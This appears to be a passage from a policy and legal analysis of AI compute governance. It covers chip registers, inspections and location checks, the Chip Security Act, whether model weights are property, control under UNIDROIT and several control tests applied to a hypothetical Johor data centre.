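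A chip register and inspections need no new technology, and inspectors can check a random sample of the chips. Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips at a site and the operator has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. If the inspector picks 300 chips at random from the register, the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the operator can neither predict which chips the inspector will ask for nor borrow replacements before the visit.

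An inspection can confirm that a chip is present, but not how much work it did last month, which matters most for a ban on large training runs. A counter inside the chip could record this work, and some designs would stop the chip when it reached a licensed limit. One proposal puts 10,000 small security blocks, each with under 40,000 transistors, on a single chip. Together they would use at most half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so the chip has room for them. The H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

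Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then China or others may have their own supply of chips without counters. He therefore thinks the methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature. He would accept chips that can be tampered with, provided inspectors could detect it afterwards, as they can with seals on nuclear material.

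Belfield's agreement could begin with what already exists, because its members would mostly be allies. The MIRI draft would depend less on counters because it would gather the chips in a few places where inspectors could watch them, but China would have to let the inspectors in.

### The American bills on chip location

Congress may require checks on the location of exported chips without waiting for a treaty. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options for these checks in the draft Chip Security Act: inspections, statements by the company, and location signals from the chip.

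Timing signals is the most demanding option. A computer at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a computer in Singapore and the chip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres, which is consistent with it being in Johor. For a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone extracts its secret key and answers from Johor in its place.

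The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The physics supports the claim that the requirements are feasible, but does not establish what the system would cost or how well it would withstand a determined smuggler.

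Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism of its choice, and one option is "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that inspections should be random, because an operator who knows the date can prepare.

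By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two other bills are to go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip exports. The Match Act would press US partners to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones, and Washington would restrict their companies directly if they did not. The Netherlands would be most affected, since the Dutch company ASML expects to earn about 20 per cent of its revenue in China this year.

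These bills would give the United States some of the benefits of a chip agreement, including a record of where chips are and similar rules among suppliers, without requiring it to promise its partners anything. Legislating is quicker than negotiating, but the bills would be a poor basis for a treaty with China. The Chinese government already suspects that American chips contain hidden functions, and it would be unlikely to accept a location system controlled only by the US government. Location checks would also fail to detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, because the chips would be in their approved location.

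## How the law defines the asset and who controls it

Before a state can act on AI resources, its law has to define what the asset is and who controls it. For years, American export controls did not cover rented computing because they applied to what a company ships, and a provider of rented computing ships nothing to the customer. Similarly, a rule that applies only to owners does not bind a company that runs machines it doesn't own.

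Such wording decided the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who copied the source code of Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system on his last day at the bank in 2009. A jury convicted him, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict in 2012. It held that code sent over the internet did not count as "goods" under the federal stolen-property law, and that the federal trade-secret law covered only products made for commerce, which excluded Goldman's system because the bank had never meant to sell it. Until Congress amended the trade-secret law that December, a developer that sold access to a model but not its weights might have had the same problem. New York's highest court later upheld a state conviction for the same act, because the state law covered any "tangible reproduction" and the copy was stored on a physical disk.

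### Whether weights are property

Unlike a contract, which binds only its parties, a property right holds against everyone. If model weights are property, a developer can claim them from someone it has no contract with, a bank can take them as security, and a state that expropriates them owes compensation.

Trade-secret law gives secret weights their best protection. Members of the World Trade Organization must protect information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model easily meet these conditions. But the law protects them only against improper methods, such as theft or breach of confidence. American law allows reverse engineering, so a rival that trains its own model on the outputs of a developer's model may break the developer's terms of use without stealing a trade secret.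 Once the weights become generally known, they are no longer a trade secret, though the developer can still sue whoever leaked them.

Countries disagree about whether a secret is property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance could not be guilty of stealing the information in it. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's secret test data could be property, for which the government might owe compensation.

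Copyright would be more useful for an open-weight model because it survives publication. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that developers probably don't hold copyright in their weights. American copyright requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights. Even if the developer's choices made it an author, weights are probably functional, like a machine part, and copyright doesn't protect function. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough for authorship.

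In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up without going to court as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

Other people may have a copyright claim on the weights even if the developer has none. In November 2025 an English court held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics that they had memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that if a model legally contains a copy of a book, downloading the model to a company server makes another copy and may infringe the author's rights. A government that copied seized weights would then also be copying the book, though a copyright owner can sue the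 US government only for money and can't get an order to stop it.

China has protected model weights without deciding that they are property. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, developed an AI model for photo effects. According to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2025), a competitor used the model's structure and parameters directly to offer similar effects. In March 2025 a Beijing appeals court ruled for Douyin under unfair-competition law and rejected copyright as a basis, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports. China's Supreme People's Court then listed the dispute among its "typical cases", which it publishes so that courts apply the law consistently, as China IP Law Update reports in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases* (2025). The ruling protects a company's competitive interest against a rival business, so it would be of little use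 against a ministry that copied the model for its own work.

### The British third category

English law traditionally divided personal property into two kinds. A "thing in possession" is a physical object, such as a chip. A "thing in action" is a right that its holder enforces by suing, such as a debt. Model weights fit neither definition, because they are not a physical object or a claim against anybody.

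The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025. Its one operative sentence provides that a thing, including a digital one, "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it falls outside the two existing categories of personal property. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025) explains that crypto-tokens and potentially other assets could fall into the resulting third category. The Commission, which advises the government on law reform, drafted the bill on which Parliament based the Act.

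The Act removes an obstacle to recognising digital assets as property but leaves judges to decide which assets qualify. Clyde & Co's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) stresses that the Act does not confirm that any particular type of asset is property. McCay, in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation*, objects that the third category consists of whatever the other two leave out, so its limits are unsettled because lawyers haven't agreed how far things in action extend.

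A judge would have to ask whether weights have the usual characteristics of property. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) lists several: third parties can identify the thing, someone can take it over, transfer it or have exclusive control of it, and it is rivalrous. The Observatory explains "rivalrous" as desirable or wanted, but the word normally means that one person's use interferes with another's. A file of weights fails that test because a thousand people can run copies without interfering with each other, whereas a bitcoin passes because its owner can spend it only once. In 2022 the Law Commission provisionally concluded that ordinary digital files failed the test for the same reason as weights.

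A developer could answer that its weights are rivalrous because each additional holder can undercut its prices and so reduce their value to it, even though many holders can use them at once. A court might accept this argument for a single well-guarded file. But it would also apply to any other valuable secret, and English judges have been reluctant to call secrets property.

### UNIDROIT's definition of control

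UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, approached digital assets through control in its 2023 *Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law*. A digital asset is an electronic record that somebody can control, and a person controls it by having three powers:

- the exclusive power to prevent others from getting substantially all of its benefit;
- the power to get substantially all of that benefit;
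- the exclusive power to transfer these powers to somebody else.

The asset itself, or the system it belongs to, must give the person these powers and let them prove that they have them. Control in this sense is a matter of fact, so a thief can have it. UNIDROIT leaves the question of whether anyone has a property right in the asset to each country's law. British lawyers take a similar view of control. According to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes report on control of digital assets*, control has the same role for digital assets as possession has for objects, because both involve the ability to give others access or deny it.

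A developer that keeps the only copies of its weights on its own guarded servers can keep others out and can run the model. It therefore has the first two powers, provided its access controls count as the relevant "system". Its power to transfer is more doubtful. When someone sends a bitcoin, a shared ledger records that the sender no longer has it. No ledger records who has a model, so a buyer has to trust the seller to delete every other copy. The developer also can't prove that nobody has already copied the file. UNIDROIT foresaw this difficulty for digital assets in general, and would have a court presume exclusivity once a person shows the relevant powers. Anyone claiming that another copy exists would then have to produce evidence.

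If the weights leak, the developer can still run them, but neither the developer nor the people who downloaded them can keep others out, so nobody has control. A court could order one downloader to delete the file, but the developer would not regain control while other copies remained.

A developer that publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, deliberately gives up the power to exclude others. It may still attach licence terms, such as a ban on military use. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* found no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms by late 2024, despite clear evidence of misuse. Published weights are the only AI resource a state does not need to seize, because it can download them.

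### Whether copying is a seizure

A state that copies secret weights and leaves the original in place has not seized them in the usual sense, because the developer still has the file and can still sell it. American courts have considered whether copying digital evidence counts as a seizure. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and downloaded data from their computers in Russia. A federal judge held in 2001 that copying the data was not a seizure, because it remained intact and accessible. Russia, however, opened a criminal case against the American agent who had downloaded it.

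In 2014 a panel of an appeals court in New York came closer to the opposite position. It held that investigators had seized an accountant's files by keeping copies for more than two years, because he had lost exclusive control of the files. The full court later decided the case on another ground and left the question open. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 includes making and keeping a copy among the ways to "seize or similarly secure" data, so member states must give their police the power to copy data, whether or not their courts consider copying a seizure.

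The 2014 reasoning fits secret weights better. Much of a closed model's value comes from competitors not having it, and under UNIDROIT's definition the developer loses control as soon as someone else has a usable copy. A state that copies the weights doesn't necessarily gain control, because the developer can still run, sell or publish the model.

How much the developer loses depends on how the state uses the copied weights. If an army only runs the copy itself, the developer loses one customer. If the state gives the weights to a domestic competitor, the loss could be enormous. *Monsanto* would support a claim for compensation in the second case, since the Supreme Court was concerned with an agency that let competitors benefit from secret data. An investment tribunal would probably also require a near-total loss of value before it called the copying an expropriation. A law meant to protect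 developers would do better to define compelled copying as a separate act, with its own conditions and compensation, than to broaden the meaning of "seizure" to cover it.

When model weights are encrypted, the key matters more than the file, because a stolen copy is useless without it. The key is often 32 bytes long. If the developer keeps it in California, police in Johor can seize the disks but can't use the model. Destroying the key also disables every encrypted copy, including any that the police have made.

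Keeping the encryption key abroad shifts power from the host state to the state where the keyholders live, because that state can compel them. Under a British law of 2000, police can demand a key, and refusal in a national security case can bring five years in prison. A developer that uses a data centre in Malaysia but keeps its keys in the United States is therefore safer from the Malaysian government but not from the US government.

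Encryption protects model weights least while the model is running, because the chip has to use them in decrypted form. Nvidia's H100 can keep data encrypted until it reaches the chip's package. But in 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from systems of this kind using equipment that cost under $1,000, and a state that seized a data centre would have the same access. A developer that expected a seizure would want to shut the model down before the police reached the servers.

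Several states could also split a key so that, for example, any two of three have to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. This would make escrow for weights more practical, as long as no party had kept a decrypted copy.

### Six tests of who controls a company or a machine

Share ownership is the easiest evidence of control to check. The American Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027, applies a 50 per cent ownership threshold at each link in a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of an operator, the rule covers the operator, although the listed company's interest is only 25 per cent. If the listed company owns 49 per cent of a holding company that owns all of the operator, the rule doesn't cover the operator. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) reports that BIS advised sellers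 to "act with caution" below 50 per cent and look for other ties, such as shared board members. A share test can also identify an owner that lacks control. Wingtech still owns its shares in Nexperia, but since October 2025 it has had no vote on nearly all of them.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, asks who has the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, closing a site or appointing managers. The power can come from a large minority stake, board seats, a special share or a contract, and it counts even if nobody has used it. This test would probably cover the 49 per cent owner, and could cover a company that owns no shares. Ordinary protections for minority investors, such as a veto on selling the whole business, don't count. The test is hard for outsiders to apply because a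 share register doesn't show who holds these powers. CFIUS can demand contracts and question the parties for weeks, but a server maker can't do that for hundreds of customers.

The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban uses a fixed ownership threshold. It treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) if people or firms based there own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly, or direct it in some other way. The low threshold covers investors who have influence without a majority, but it also covers passive ones, such as a Chinese pension fund that owns 21 per cent of a Singapore operator and never votes. Companies can also easily plan around a published number. When TikTok's American business moved into a joint venture in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. It reportedly also licensed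 its recommendation algorithm to the venture, and its remaining influence probably depends more on that licence than on whether it owns 19.9 or 20 per cent.

BIS uses a headquarters test for rented computing, which doesn't cover a company if its founder moves the top parent company to Singapore. The test would probably still class Nexperia as Chinese, even though its Chinese parent can't give it orders.

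Under a test based on operation, control belongs to whoever runs the machines from day to day. This test covers a local firm that runs a data centre for a distant owner, and it is the best guide to who can carry out an order immediately. But an operator that rents out whole servers may not know what its customers do with them, and an owner can often replace the operator. American judges combine operation with legal rights when they ask about "possession, custody, or control" of data. BIS combines tests differently. According to WilmerHale, whoever has the chips must get the licence, but whether one is needed depends on where the customers have their headquarters.

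The last test is who has the technical power to switch the asset off. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine. CNN reported that the machines reached Chechnya but that nobody could start them because someone had locked them remotely. This test would identify whoever locked the machines, which a share register couldn't, but that person couldn't use them either. The test identifies those who can block an asset's use, but not those who can put it to work. With AI, many parties may be able to block use, including the electricity company.

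### One data centre in Johor

Suppose a Singapore company owns and runs a data centre in Johor. It has pledged 1,000 H100s there to an American bank as security for a loan, and rents them to the Malaysian subsidiary of a group based in Hangzhou. Other servers in the building store an American developer's encrypted model weights. The developer serves Asian customers from there and keeps the key in California. None of the contracts grants unusual rights, and all the subsidiaries are wholly owned.

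| Test | Chips | Rented computing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent of the shares | Singapore company | Singapore company as provider, Chinese group through the customer | American developer, if anyone can own weights |
| Power to decide important matters | Singapore company | Singapore company for the site, Chinese group for the customer | American developer |
| 20 per cent owned from an adversary country | Nobody | Chinese group, through the customer | Nobody |
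| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Singapore company | Chinese group, through the customer | American developer |
| Operation | Singapore company | Singapore company runs the servers, the Chinese group's subsidiary chooses the jobs | Singapore company stores them, the developer runs the model |
| Power to switch off | Singapore company or Malaysia | Singapore company or Malaysia | American developer by withholding the key, Singapore company or Malaysia by cutting the power |
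| UNIDROIT's definition | Doesn't apply to objects | Doesn't apply to services | American developer, while nobody else has a usable copy |

BIS would require a licence in this case, because 1,000 H100s have about 15.8 million TPP, above its limit of 12 million, and the customer's ultimate parent is in China. If the Chinese group instead bought 30 per cent of the Singapore company and rented no chips, the headquarters test would no longer cover the arrangement, but a rule modelled on the TikTok law would. The group would then have a say in a data centre but no use of its chips. Which arrangement should worry Washington more depends on whether it fears Chinese training runs or Chinese influence over infrastructure.

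The American bank doesn't appear in the table, although it might end up with the chips. A lender normally has no say in who uses the collateral until the borrower defaults. CFIUS likewise treats lenders to American businesses as having no such say, but reconsiders when a default is close. If the bank repossessed the chips, an American cloud company could take them over sooner than a Malaysian bidder, who would need a licence from BIS.

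Malaysia appears only in the row on switching off, because the other tests are about companies and their property. A treaty that used any one of those other tests alone would leave out Malaysia, even though its police could empty the building. The United States doesn't appear in any row because its claim on the chips, through the foreign direct product rule, depends on how they were made, regardless of who controls them now.

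### One definition or several

Lawmakers could write one definition of control for every AI resource. For example, a person could be said to control a resource if they can decide who may use, move, copy or sell it. The best argument for this is that companies turn one resource into another. A Chinese group can rent chips in Johor, train a model and send the weights to China. BIS now restricts the renting but has no standing control on the weights. With one definition, the same duties could apply to the resource in each form. Negotiators would also have one text to agree on instead of four.

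The powers in such a definition rarely belong to one person. They also do not suit every asset, since a service cannot be moved and weights can spread without being sold. In Johor, the Singapore company, the Chinese group, the developer and Malaysia each have at least one of the four powers over something in the building. Officials would have to decide afterwards which of them had control, and companies could not predict the result. Meta had this problem with Manus, which had its headquarters in Singapore but which Beijing regarded as Chinese.

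The alternative is a definition for each resource:

- For chips, the controller could be whoever possesses them or has the right to move or sell them. Inspectors can check this against a register, and banks already work with such rights. The definition would miss renting entirely.
- For rented capacity, it could be whoever chooses the jobs, with limits on total computing instead of speed. A limit on totals would stop customers from avoiding the rule by renting a smaller cluster for longer, but providers would have to keep detailed usage records, and customers could still split their work among several providers.
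- For weights, it could be whoever can keep others from a usable copy, which usually means whoever has the keys. Published weights would then have no controller, and governments would have no reason to order a developer to recall what it can't. But a court could never be certain that a secret copy didn't exist.
- For access to a model, it could be whoever can open and close accounts. The Commerce Department's order over Fable 5 was really about access, and a law on access could have required reasons, notice and a way to appeal. The danger is that such a law covers millions of harmless users and gives governments a regular way to cut them off.

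Separate definitions seem better, mainly because a company can check them in advance. Shipping has long worked this way. The law gives different rights and duties to a ship's owner, the charterer who directs its voyages, the bank that holds a mortgage on it and the state whose flag it flies. Separate definitions would need a rule for cases where one asset is used to produce another. For example, a provider could have a duty to report when a customer uses more than a certain amount of computing to train a model and takes the weights abroad. Providers would find this hard to do, because a customer that encrypts its work can hide both the training and the weights.
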